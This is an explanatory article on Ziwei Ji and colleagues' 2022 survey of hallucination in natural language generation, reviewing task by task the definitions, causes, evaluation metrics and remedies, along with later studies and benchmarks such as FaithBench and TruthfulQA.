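# Ziwei Ji's survey of hallucination in language generation, task by task

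## The 2022 survey and the definitions it applies to every task

Natural language generation is the branch of computing that produces text, such as article summaries, conversational replies, answers to questions, descriptions of numerical tables, and translations. Neural networks took over most of this work in the late 2010s, especially those built on the Transformer, a design from 2017. Their output is fluent but often contains things the input does not support, which researchers call hallucination. For example, a summarizer may get a year wrong, or a translation system may add a friend who isn't in the original sentence.

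"Hallucination" originally had a more positive meaning. Baker and Kanade used it in computer vision in 2000 for programs that deliberately fill in plausible detail, such as software that sharpens a blurred picture. Vision researchers later also applied it to captions that wrongly name objects absent from the image, which is close to its meaning in language generation. The term is loosely comparable to its use in psychology, where a person who hallucinates perceives something that feels real but that no outside stimulus produced. Hallucinated text likewise seems to be based on something real.

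In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) set out to review hallucination across all the major text tasks. They worked at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, where Ziwei Ji, the first author, studied mainly hallucination as a doctoral student of Pascale Fung, the last author. The earlier reviews they knew of each covered a single task, either summarization (Maynez and colleagues, 2020; Huang and colleagues, 2021) or translation (Lee and colleagues, 2019). Research was much further along on some tasks than on others, so they hoped that people working on neglected tasks could borrow concepts, metrics and remedies from well-studied ones.

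The survey exists in several versions, which differ in coverage. The preprint that the team posted online in February 2022 has ten authors and five task chapters, on summarization, dialogue, question answering, descriptions of data and translation. In November 2022 the team added a chapter on vision-language generation (image captions and questions about images) and an eleventh author, Wenliang Dai. In February 2024 it added a chapter on large language models, the general-purpose text models behind chatbots. *ACM Computing Surveys* published the survey in March 2023 (volume 55, issue 12). The journal version's abstract lists only the five text tasks, and Dai is not among its authors, so the vision-language chapter probably exists only in the preprint.

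### Contradicting the source and going beyond it

Ji and colleagues define hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided, where the source is whatever the output should be based on, such as the article being summarized. From earlier work they take a division into two kinds, which they illustrate with a news article about vaccines. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. The article says that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, so a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. An extrinsic hallucination can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. The article mentions that clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun but names no country, so a summary that says China has started such trials contains an extrinsic hallucination.

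The sentence about China was true, since Chinese developers had vaccines in trials in 2020. "Extrinsic" means only that the source can neither confirm nor refute a statement. A model may have learned the fact in training, and correct background can make a summary more informative. Ji and colleagues grant this, but report that most researchers still treat such additions with caution because nobody can verify them from the source. The definition also covers the survey's example of a privacy risk. Carlini and colleagues found in 2020 that people can prompt a language model into reproducing email addresses and phone numbers from its training text. These count as hallucinations under the survey's definition, even though the addresses are real, because they were not in the input.

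Faithfulness is agreement with the source, the opposite of hallucination. Factuality is agreement with the facts, but researchers differed over where to look for the facts. Dong and colleagues (2020) took them from the source, which makes factuality the same as faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues (2020) took them from the world, and the survey follows their usage. Under this usage, a text can be factual but unfaithful, like the claim about Chinese trials, or faithful but false, like a summary that repeats a mistake in its article. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) uses "hallucination" more broadly, for conflict with real-world facts as well as with what the user supplied. The computational linguist Kees van Deemter later criticised the 2022 survey's definitions, and in 2024 and 2025 other researchers redrew them for large language models.

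### What counts as the source, and how much invention users accept

The source for a summary is a document. For a description of data, it is something non-linguistic, such as a table of points and wins from a basketball game. For dialogue, it is the conversation so far, sometimes with sentences of background knowledge given to the system. Ji and colleagues judge the tolerance for unsupported content to be very low in summaries and data descriptions, where the reader wants only the content of the source. They judge it to be higher in dialogue, especially in open-ended chat, because a chat system also has to keep its user interested, and a reply with an opinion or an extra fact may do that better than a strictly grounded one. They base these judgments on the purpose of each kind of text, not on a threshold or measured rate.

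The other tasks fit the scheme less well. Work on question answering had no standard definition of hallucination in 2022, and most of it looked for contradictions with world knowledge. This treats the world itself as the source, which removes the survey's distinction between faithfulness and factuality for that task. In translation, the source is the sentence to translate, but most researchers used "hallucination" only for output completely disconnected from that sentence. Most of them would consider one wrong year in a translation an ordinary error, though the same mistake in a summary counts as a hallucination. Hallucination rates from summarization and translation research therefore cannot be compared directly.

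### Where hallucination comes from

Some causes of hallucination lie in the training data. The main one is source-reference divergence, which means that the reference, the human-written text a model learns to reproduce, contains statements that its paired source does not. Low-effort data collection often produces it. WikiBio, a biography-generation dataset, pairs the infobox of a Wikipedia page (its panel of basic facts) with the page's first sentence. Dhingra and colleagues (2019) found that 62% of those first sentences contain information missing from the infobox. Because training pushes a model to reproduce the reference, most WikiBio examples push it to write details that the input cannot supply. The model then also adds unsupported details when it writes about people who were not in its training data.

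Duplicates are another fault of large datasets. Lee and colleagues (2021) showed that text repeated many times in the training corpus biases a model towards reproducing it from memory. In some tasks, however, the divergence is not a fault. People in conversation bring up opinions and facts that nobody has mentioned before, and a model trained on their conversations learns to do the same. Thoroughly cleaning such data would remove much of what makes it conversational.

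Better data alone would not eliminate hallucination. Parikh and colleagues (2020) found that it persists even when source and reference hardly diverge, so Ji and colleagues also look for causes in how models learn and generate text. Most of the systems they reviewed had an encoder, which turns the input into numerical representations, and a decoder, which uses them to write the output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An encoder that has learned false correlations gives the decoder a distorted representation of the input. Even when the representation is accurate, the decoder can use the wrong part of it and mix up facts about two similar people or places.

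Hallucination is also linked to how the decoder picks each token. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Always taking the most probable one tends to give dull text, so many systems use top-k sampling, which draws at random from the k most probable tokens. Dziri and colleagues (2021) found that this kind of sampling, which makes output more varied, is associated with more hallucination. Ji and colleagues conjecture that this is because random draws lead the text in unexpected directions.

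Exposure bias is a mismatch between training and use. During training, the model predicts token number t from the input x and the correct preceding tokens of the reference, r₁ to rₜ₋₁. In use there is no reference, and it has to continue from the tokens it has generated itself, g₁ to gₜ₋₁:

- in training: P(next token | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)
- in use: P(next token | x, g₁, …, gₜ₋₁)

If the model generates a wrong token, it is then continuing a kind of text it never saw in training, so the next token is more likely to be wrong too. Errors can accumulate this way, and the risk is greatest in long outputs.

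The last cause became more important as models grew. A model pretrained on a large body of text stores much of it in its weights, and researchers call this parametric knowledge. It helps with most tasks, but Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that large pretrained models give it priority over the input, so when an input document differs from what the weights hold, the output may follow the weights. Unlike the other causes, this one does not obviously affect a more knowledgeable model less. Ji and colleagues do not estimate how much each cause contributes, but they divide the remedies the same way as the causes, into those that repair the data and those that change the model, its training or its decoding.

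### Why word overlap misses it, and three checks that do better

For years researchers scored generated text by counting the words and short word sequences it shares with a human reference. BLEU, developed for translation, measures roughly how much of the output also occurs in the reference, while ROUGE, developed for summarization, mostly measures how much of the reference appears in the output. Neither was designed to detect false statements. If the reference is "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019", an output that replaces 2019 with 2021 matches seven words of eight. The accurate sentence "US regulators cleared a vaccine against Ebola for the first time in 2019" scores worse because only six of its thirteen words match.

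A second problem follows from the WikiBio figure. These scores compare the output with the reference and ignore the source, so when the reference contains unsupported details, a model can gain points by producing the same details and lose points by leaving them out. Falke and colleagues (2019) found hallucination in 25% of the summaries from systems that were then state of the art by such measures. Studies of other tasks found that the traditional scores agree poorly with human judgments of hallucination.

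Three kinds of automatic check use other models to assess a text's content. The most literal kind extracts facts. A model reduces each text to triples of subject, relation and object, and a program compares them. For example, "Brad Pitt was born in 1963" becomes (Brad Pitt, born-in, 1963). If a generated sentence gives the wrong year and becomes (Brad Pitt, born-in, 1961), the mismatch is counted as a hallucination. The comparison ignores words that state nothing checkable. The method's weakness is the extractor, because the comparison is unreliable if the extractor misreads or misses a fact.

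Question answering compares the generated text with its source indirectly. One model produces questions and answers from the generated text. For the faulty Ebola summary, one question might be when regulators approved the vaccine, with the answer 2021. Another model answers the same question from the source and gets 2019. The less the two sets of answers agree, the higher the hallucination score. Researchers have used this method for summaries, dialogue and descriptions of data, but it adds a second model that can make mistakes.

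The remaining family uses entailment models, which predict whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or is left undecided by it. The faithfulness score is the probability that the source entails the output. The three verdicts correspond well to the survey's categories, with "contradicts" matching intrinsic hallucination and "undecided" matching extrinsic. Honovich and colleagues (2021) found this approach less sensitive to differences in wording than token-matching checks, a group in which the survey includes fact extraction and question answering.

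However, Falke and colleagues found that ready-made entailment models transfer poorly to summaries. Judging a whole sentence also doesn't show where the error is, so Goyal and Durrett (2020) tested the grammatical links between words one by one. Entailment is not quite the same as faithfulness, either. Given "Putin is president", annotators of entailment data could reasonably accept "Putin is U.S. president" as following from it or call it undecided, but the sentence is unfaithful because the source doesn't support "U.S." Several groups have therefore built training data specifically for faithfulness, either by automatically inserting errors into good text or by having people label real outputs.

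Human evaluation remained one of the most common methods. Annotators rate outputs on a scale or compare them with other outputs. The quality they judge goes by names such as faithfulness, fidelity, factual consistency and correctness, and some ratings also penalise outputs for leaving content out. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues (2025) reviewed such evaluations and found that papers frequently omit the guidelines, the interface design, the agreement between annotators or who the annotators were. These omissions also affect automatic checks, because researchers judge those checks by how well they agree with human labels.

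## Summaries, descriptions of data and dialogue

Automatic summarizers of the late 2010s often wrongly joined parts of the source. One news article reported that Prince George could soon be an older brother, because the duchess was due to give birth to her second child in mid-to-late April. The summary described Prince George as giving birth to her second child.

In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) checked three leading systems on a sample of 100 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail stories. Nine crowdworkers compared each summary with its article, and a summary counted as incorrect if any sentence in it was wrong. A system from 2017 got 8% of its summaries wrong. Two systems from 2018 got 26% and 25% wrong, although both had higher ROUGE scores than the older one. Falke and colleagues attributed the difference to the newer systems rephrasing their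 articles more freely.

Hallucinations were far more common in a harder version of the task, reducing a BBC article to one sentence. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, tested four systems on 500 articles. Trained annotators found hallucinations in 73% to 79% of each system's summaries and in 76.9% of the human-written references. BBC journalists had written the references as introductions to their own stories, so they often contain facts that the rest of the article does not repeat.

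The systems had therefore learned from their references to add facts, but not which facts to add. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true, but found that over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. They argued that a summary may use background knowledge if the result is better and still factual. Even by that looser standard, only 34.7% of the best system's summaries were acceptable. That system was the only one of the four that started from a pretrained model.

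### Checking a long document sentence by sentence

Entailment models seemed a natural way to catch such errors. In the BBC study, their scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for ROUGE and only 0.04 for a question-answering check. The question-answering check did poorly partly because the generated questions can miss the error. For a partly hallucinated summary of a football match, the question was which team Leeds United had beaten. The article and the summary gave the same answer, so the summary passed.

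Choosing between summaries with an entailment model worked less well at first. Falke and colleagues had one summarizer produce 100 candidates for each article and kept the one with the highest score:

- score = average, over the summary's sentences, of the highest probability that any one source sentence entails that sentence

The formula takes the highest probability because one source sentence is enough to support a claim, and it takes the average because every claim needs support. On the test articles, this selection raised the share of incorrect summaries from 26% to 29%. The increase could be chance, but the method clearly did not help. One article reported that a former prime minister's home had opened for inspection a day after his death. All five entailment models the team tried gave a probability of at least 96% to the claim that the home "was built for inspection", probably because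 it shares so many words with the source.

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, blamed earlier failures on a mismatch in length. Entailment datasets mostly pair single sentences, so models trained on them have little training on whole articles. In their example, a model compared a whole four-sentence document with a three-sentence summary and gave a 91% probability of entailment, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence. They then ran the model on all twelve pairs of sentences. The highest entailment scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The low third score identified the unsupported sentence and brought the average down to 0.67. Their stronger version replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the scores for a summary sentence, because a single outlier can otherwise make a false claim appear supported.

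This version reached 74.4% balanced accuracy on six collections of labelled summaries, compared with 69.4% for the best earlier method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%. With one entailment model, using short passages instead of whole texts raised the score from 56.4% to 73.5%.

But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2019 formula already worked sentence by sentence. The quality of the entailment model also mattered. Laban and colleagues found that an older model of the kind used in 2019 did poorly even on single sentences, while a newer one with extra training on fact-checking examples scored 72.1% on whole documents.

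### Training against errors and correcting drafts

Contrastive training gives a summarizer examples of bad summaries as well as the good ones used in ordinary training. In Cao and Wang's method, which Ji and colleagues describe, the human reference is the good example, and a program generates hallucinated summaries as the bad ones. For the Ebola article, a bad example might be the reference with 2021 in place of 2019. The summarizer learns to tell the good and bad examples apart. The method depends on good references, but three quarters of those in the BBC data contain unsupported details.

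Some methods correct a summary after it is generated, without changing the summarizer. Some correctors find a doubtful phrase and replace it, for instance by using a question-answering model to find the replacement in the source. Another approach swaps names in the draft for names that occur in the source and picks the best of the resulting versions. The HERMAN system checks only quantities, such as dates and sums of money, and chooses the candidate summary whose numbers the source supports best. These methods need little training data and work with any summarizer, but the edits tend to produce ungrammatical sentences. Laban and colleagues note that one corrector, trained on summaries that a program had corrupted by fixed rules, did not transfer well to the errors real summarizers make.

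In an earlier remedy, *Faithful to the Original* (2017), Cao and colleagues used language-analysis tools to extract short statements of fact from the source, then gave these to the summarizer along with the original sentence. They reported 80% fewer fake summaries on a benchmark of single-sentence inputs. A similar idea failed badly with a large language model in a 2025 study of medical notes.

### Summaries by large language models

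That study is also one of the most careful recent counts. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had a language model write notes from transcripts of 25 primary-care consultations, under 18 different prompts and workflows. Fifty doctors checked the 450 notes on the team's own platform and found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences, or 1.47%. This rate isn't directly comparable with the higher figures from 2019 and 2020, which counted whole summaries rather than sentences. The 191 sentences amount to an average of about 0.4 per note.

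The doctors also counted omissions, meaning relevant statements in the consultation that the note left out. They found 1,712, or 3.45% of the transcript sentences. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. By this test, 44% of the hallucinations and 17% of the omissions were major, but there were more major omissions in total (286) than major hallucinations (84).

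When the model first broke the transcript into concise facts and then wrote the note from them, 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations, compared with 4 under a plainer structured prompt. Major omissions rose from 24 to 47. Cao and colleagues had kept the original sentence next to the extracted facts, but here the facts replaced the transcript, so the model probably couldn't recover anything the extraction lost or distorted.

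*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports much higher hallucination rates, 23% to 25%, in small open models' summaries of stroke procedures. The most common error was giving the wrong side of the body, which made up 45% of the hallucinations.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses FaithBench, a collection of 750 human-labeled summaries of news and encyclopedia text by ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Annotators found unwanted hallucinations in 396 of the summaries, or 53%. In another 84, the worst hallucinations were "benign", meaning that world knowledge supported them but the article did not. FaithBench uses the 75 articles on which automatic detectors disagreed most, so 53% is not a normal error rate. All ten models are old by the standards of late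 2026.

The detectors remained mediocre. The best one that Tamber and colleagues tested averaged 77.4% balanced accuracy across four collections, and none exceeded 69% on FaithBench. Accuracy rose to 84% when the team showed a language model nine summaries of an article, with human annotations, before asking it to judge a tenth, but this method only works for articles that people have already annotated. This is why labels from the first studies are still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of frontier models, uses 400 examples from the 2019 study and 1,250 from the BBC study to test whether a model can recognize an unfaithful summary.

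### Descriptions of data

A system that describes data works from a table or database record, so a reader can check many of its claims cell by cell. In the survey's example, a table lists the Houston Rockets with 18 wins and 5 losses, but the generated report of their basketball game gives their record as 18-4. This is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the table. The report's claim that Houston has won two straight games and six of its last seven is extrinsic, because the table has no information on earlier results. Such claims get into the training references because sports reporters follow the whole season and often write them.

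One test for this task compares two language models word by word. The first has learned only from the human-written descriptions and never sees a table. The second has learned from the tables and descriptions together. Both go through the finished text and assign a probability to each token, given the text before it. A token counts as hallucinated if

- P(token | preceding text) > P(token | preceding text, table)

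and the text's hallucination rate is the number of such tokens divided by the total. Suppose the model without the table gives the "4" in "18-4" a probability of 10%, since it is a plausible number of losses. The other model has the 5 in front of it and gives the "4" only 2%, so the test marks it. For a correct "5", the second model's probability would be much higher than the first's. The test needs no human labels, but it measures predictability, not truth. If the training reports often mention winning streaks that their tables lack, the model with the table learns to expect them too, and an invented streak may pass.

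To reduce hallucination, Filippova used these estimates to tag every training example with its level of hallucination. The model learned what each level looks like, and she then asked for the lowest level when it generated text. This keeps the noisy examples in use. Other teams cleaned the data instead. For ToTTo, Parikh and colleagues' dataset of Wikipedia tables with certain cells highlighted, annotators edited existing Wikipedia sentences to remove whatever the table did not support. They also replaced references to missing context and fixed the grammar.

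Planning splits generation into two steps. A planner first selects the records to mention and their order, for example the final score, then Houston's record, then Denver's. A second model turns this plan into sentences. If the plan includes no winning streak, the second model is less likely to mention one, though it can still miscopy a 5 as a 4. Ji and colleagues warn that errors can also grow between the two steps, because the second model follows the plan even when it is bad. Some later systems therefore train a single model to plan and write.

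Tamber and colleagues tested their method for detecting hallucinations on descriptions of businesses that language models had written from Yelp records. A language model given no examples judged the descriptions with 75.1% balanced accuracy, and one given annotated descriptions of the same business reached 85.1%.

### Errors the two categories miss

The most exact criticism of the survey's definitions also concerns descriptions of data. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) imagines an input with three facts about a place: it is a restaurant, the food is Italian and the price is low. He then tests whether each possible output follows from the input and whether the input follows from the output, and a perfect description passes both tests.

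| Output | Follows from the input? | Input follows from it? | Category in the 2022 survey | van Deemter's category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an Italian restaurant" | yes | no | none | too weak |
| "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | no | yes | extrinsic | too strong |
| "a veggie restaurant" | no | no | extrinsic | logically independent |
| "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | no | no | intrinsic | contradictory |

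The survey's scheme puts the second and third outputs in the same category, even though the second includes everything in the input plus one unsupported detail and the third lacks the input's cuisine and price. The first output has no category because the survey's definition of hallucination doesn't include omissions.

van Deemter adds that the survey does not discuss omission. This is true of its definitions but not of its metrics. Ji and colleagues describe a measure of how many table records a text covers, and an entailment check by Dušek and Kasner that runs in both directions, once for hallucinations and once for omissions. In one passage they even call missing values a form of hallucination. So the survey's definition excludes an error that some of its own measures count.

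He acknowledges that his replacement has limits. It applies in full only when the text should express everything in the input. A summary has to leave things out, so the second test cannot apply to it unchanged. The scheme also doesn't measure how much information is wrong. It puts "The cat is on the mat" in the same category as "a veggie restaurant", since both are logically independent of the input.

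Logic also does not show how much an error matters. In 2025 Reiter, in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objected to the common practice of treating hallucination as yes-or-no. If a consultation summary wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, but wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting probably has no effect. A system that hallucinates more can therefore be better if fewer of its hallucinations are serious. The medical counts support him. Most omissions in the consultation notes were minor, and *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that individual errors by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a low potential for harm on average.

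A true sentence can mislead too. Reiter cites a basketball report stating that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas added 15. Thomas played for the other team. Each statement matches the table, so checking them one at a time finds no error, but most readers will wrongly believe that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. Reiter would call this a hallucination. His definition therefore depends on what readers understand, which is harder to measure than agreement with a table.

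### Booking a hotel and making conversation

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a user do something specific, such as book a hotel. Usually, one module selects what to tell the user and another puts it into words. The first might pass on two slots, or labelled values, giving the name as Pickwick Hotel and the price range as moderate. A reply that gives the price range as high contradicts the source, while one that places the hotel in San Diego adds information that is not in the source.

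The slot error rate counts such mistakes:

- slot error rate = (missing slots + redundant slots) / total slots in the source

"The Pickwick Hotel in San Diego has moderate prices" has no missing slot and one redundant slot, so its rate is (0 + 1) / 2, or 50%. "The Pickwick Hotel is a hotel" leaves out the price and adds nothing, so its rate is (1 + 0) / 2, also 50%. "The Pickwick Hotel is in San Diego" makes both mistakes and scores 100%. The measure counts omissions, as van Deemter would want, but a single total cannot show whether the user received an invented address or just no price. A wrong price counts as two errors if the program compares values (moderate is missing, high is redundant) and as none if it only checks that some price is present.

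Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the system for slot consistency, which means expressing exactly the slots it received. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead restricted the decoder to replies whose structure matches the input. Both methods need an explicit list of slots. A single model that handles the whole conversation may not have one, and could recommend the Raffles Hotel, which is in Singapore, to someone looking for a room in Hong Kong.

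Open-domain chat has no set task, such as making a booking, and often no fixed source. A typical fault is self-contradiction, as when a chatbot gives one name when asked "What is your name?" and another when asked "May I ask your name?" Models of the time often processed only the last few turns of a conversation, which made the problem worse. Researchers responded by creating longer test conversations, averaging over 40 utterances, and by giving systems written character descriptions to follow, such as "I like to ski."

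Other errors in dialogue concern facts about the outside world. In the survey's tennis example, the system is given a sentence about Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal, Novak Djokovic and Andy Murray, and replies that it likes "Roger Nadal" the most. When a dataset records which sentence a human speaker relied on, the Knowledge F1 score measures how many words the system's reply shares with that sentence. A variant counts only rare words, because common ones overlap by accident. Like other word-matching scores, both can miss an error such as "Roger Nadal" because every word in it comes from the source.

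The main remedy was retrieval. Shuster and colleagues (2021) added a component that looks up relevant text before the system replies. According to Ji and colleagues, this substantially reduced hallucination without making the system a worse conversation partner. Dziri and colleagues (2021) corrected replies afterwards. One model marked doubtful names, and another fetched replacements from a knowledge graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Ji continued this line of work with *RHO* (2022), which grounds open-domain replies in knowledge to reduce hallucination.

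These efforts do not fit well with the survey's judgment that dialogue tolerates more hallucination than summaries do. Hotel booking clearly doesn't tolerate more, since its source is as exact as a basketball table. Ji and colleagues accept invented content in open chat only if it involves no severe factual issues. When a chat system had a knowledge source, most researchers treated anything outside it as a fault, as they did with summaries.

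The tolerance for unsourced statements in dialogue seems to cover opinions and small talk, but not facts. "I like Djokovic" needs no source, but a claim about his ranking does, even in the same friendly reply. Van Deemter considers conflict with world knowledge the most important error in later, open-ended uses of language models, ahead of conflict with the user's prompt or the system's own earlier output.

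## Question answering, translation and images

Question answering consists almost entirely of factual claims, like the one about Djokovic's ranking, which need a source. Ji and colleagues name world knowledge as that source in their general comparison of tasks, but they use Wikipedia pages in their chapter on systems that write full answers, often a paragraph long.

They give two examples. Asked about the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a system replied that it is an index of 30 major US stock indexes. This is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts Wikipedia, which describes an index of 30 prominent companies. Asked to define "Sadducee", a system described a person who acts deceitfully. They call this extrinsic because the source pages do not confirm the definition. If the source were world knowledge, hallucinations would rarely be extrinsic, because the facts would confirm or contradict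 nearly every answer. If the source is a set of web pages, an answer, like a summary, can be faithful to the source but false.

Whether answers are checked against world knowledge or the retrieved web pages also affects which part of the system is at fault. A retriever fetches documents, and a generator writes the answer from them. Suppose someone asks when regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine and the retriever fetches a page about a different vaccine. The generator may copy that page's date correctly, giving an answer that matches the page but is factually wrong. Ji and colleagues count retriever failures as one of two origins of hallucination in this task, which makes more sense if answers are checked against world knowledge. The other origin is a generator that contradicts or goes beyond its documents. Both failures can occur together, as when an irrelevant page leads the generator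 to fill the gap from memory.

Su and colleagues' remedy, "read before generate", uses a reading-comprehension model to predict which parts of the retrieved documents bear on the answer. The generator then receives these predictions along with the documents, so it can concentrate on the relevant passages. This requires an extra model, and it cannot find an answer that the retriever failed to fetch. To estimate faithfulness, the team took questions with known short answers and counted how often the long answers contained the short ones. By this measure, an answer with the right year and three invented details would still count as faithful. Nobody had compared the measure with human judgments of faithfulness.

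Later tests supply the documents themselves, which removes the retriever from the comparison. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe two of them in *HalluLens*. ANAH 2.0 supplies accurate documents and labels each sentence of the answer as free of hallucination, contradictory or unverifiable. Among open models, the share of hallucinated sentences ranged from 5.33% for Qwen1.5-14B to 58.16% for LLaMA-7B. Bang, Ji and colleagues attribute LLaMA-7B's high rate mainly to differences between languages. FaithEval supplies documents that are noisy or contradict well-known facts, and the model has to answer from them anyway. A model that corrects a false document therefore fails FaithEval, although it would pass a test of factuality.

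### TruthfulQA and its wrong answers

Some tests supply no documents. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance, that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They wanted to catch "imitative falsehoods", which a model produces because they are likely in its training text. They tried candidate questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without this filter. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 predicted seven years of bad luck, while the smallest explained what a mirror is.

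The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. "No comment" counts as truthful, so a model could score 100% without answering anything. Lin and colleagues therefore also counted answers that were both true and informative. The model gave such answers to 21% of the questions, and the person to 87%.

Larger models generally did worse. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception, so the wording alone probably does not explain the result. Lin and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning models with an objective other than imitating web text is a more promising way to improve truthfulness than scaling them up. Ji and colleagues repeat this conclusion.

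Newer scores on the test cannot show whether they were right. Bang and colleagues found that TruthfulQA is saturated because its questions have entered training data, that some of its reference answers are wrong, and that its metrics penalise models too heavily. Lin and colleagues had earlier asked an outside researcher to check 100 questions. The researcher disagreed with 7% of the reference answers, though Lin's team suspected that some of the disagreements were the researcher's own mistakes.

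The multiple-choice version was also flawed, because a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions (TurnTrout, 2025, *Gaming TruthfulQA*). In response, the test's creators introduced a version that pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one of similar length and format. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to the human baseline on it. But *Judging by the Cover* reports that six surface features, such as word count and the number of negations, still help to tell the true answers from the false ones. A high score may therefore reflect memorized questions or the style of the answers as well as truthfulness.

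### Translations unrelated to their source

The survey's two categories, intrinsic and extrinsic, cover many translation errors that the field's narrower use of "hallucination" leaves out. Ji and colleagues take an example from Zhou and colleagues, a Chinese sentence meaning "Mike goes to the bookstore on Thursday." The translation "Jerry doesn't go to the bookstore on Thursday" is an intrinsic hallucination, and a translation that adds that Mike goes happily and with a friend is an extrinsic one. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, explicitly exclude wrong names from hallucinations because they consider a wrong name an attempt at translation.

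In its narrower sense, "hallucination" covers much stranger output. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, distinguish detached from oscillatory hallucinations. In the survey's example of a detached hallucination, a German sentence about the need for more rigorous controls became "Blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by a remark on the privilege of fighting. In its oscillatory example, a sentence about a company's output reaching 30 million pizzas in 1995 became one about the United States that contains "has been in the" three times.

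Guerreiro and colleagues found that many fluent hallucinations keep some connection with the source. They call these strongly detached, as opposed to fully detached. For example, one system translated a complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm as a statement that a hotel is in the centre of Stockholm. Strong detachment lies between the two definitions, and no measured threshold separates bad translations from hallucinations.

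Researchers devised several ways to detect such output automatically. One is to change the input slightly, such as by adding a common word at the start, and translate it again. If the second translation is about something completely different, the system was probably not relying on the sentence. Raunak and colleagues traced hallucinations that appear after such changes to unusual training examples the model had memorized. They linked hallucinations that occur without any change to noise in the training data, such as sentences paired with the wrong translation.

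Another method examines attention, the weights that determine how much the decoder draws on each source token as it writes. In a good translation, attention covers the whole sentence over the course of decoding. In a hallucination, it tends to stay on one point. Entropy measures how widely the average weights a₁, a₂, … are spread:

- entropy = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

For a source of four tokens, equal weights of 0.25 give an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms). If one token has a weight of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17, which suggests that most of the sentence has little effect on the translation.

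Oscillation is easier to detect. Raunak and colleagues count how often the most frequent four-word phrase occurs in the translation and in the source, and flag a poor translation if its count is at least two higher than the source's. In the pizza example, "has been in the" occurs three times and no four-word phrase in the German occurs more than once, so the difference is exactly two. They also check for identical translations of different source sentences.

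The remedies follow from the suspected causes. Filtering removes repetitive and mismatched pairs from the training data. Junczys-Dowmunt scored each pair with two translation models trained on clean data and penalised pairs on which they disagreed. Zhou and colleagues worked on single words instead. They had a language model replace some words in correct translations, and trained a detector to recognize the replacements. When they then trained a translator on noisy machine-made translations, they left out the loss for every word the detector flagged:

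- training loss = −Σ log P(token | source, preceding tokens), summed only over tokens not flagged

If a training translation of the bookstore sentence includes "with his friend", the translation model still learns from the rest of it but gets no reward for predicting those words. According to Ji and colleagues, this greatly reduced hallucination and improved BLEU.

### Most of the detectors fail on ordinary text

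Hallucinations are rare in ordinary translation, so most studies provoked them with altered inputs or unfamiliar subject matter. Guerreiro and colleagues instead trained a German–English translation model on clean data and ran it on about 1.3 million held-out sentences of the same kind. They used hallucination detectors to pick out suspicious translations, and professional translators examined 3,415 of them. Although the selection favoured bad output, 60% were correct and only 294, or 9%, were hallucinations.

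The repeated-phrase check raised no false alarms but caught only 32 of the 86 oscillatory hallucinations. The check for repeated translations flagged 47 outputs, of which 18 were correct and only 10 were hallucinations. Another check flagged translations that concentrated attention on the marker that ends the source sentence, but nearly all of them were correct. Counting the source words that receive very little attention worked much better. The detector that Zhou and colleagues had trained on artificial replacements was one of the worst, probably because replacing a few words produces nothing like a detached translation. This does not refute their training method, which only needs to find unsupported words in noisy data.

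The best detector that works without a human reference was the translator's own confidence:

- confidence = (1/L) Σ log P(token k | source, preceding tokens)

Here L is the number of tokens in the translation, and dividing by it prevents long translations from scoring low just for their length. The translator computes these probabilities anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. It performed as well as COMET, a trained quality measure that compares the output with a human reference. The version of COMET that uses no reference missed almost all the fully detached hallucinations.

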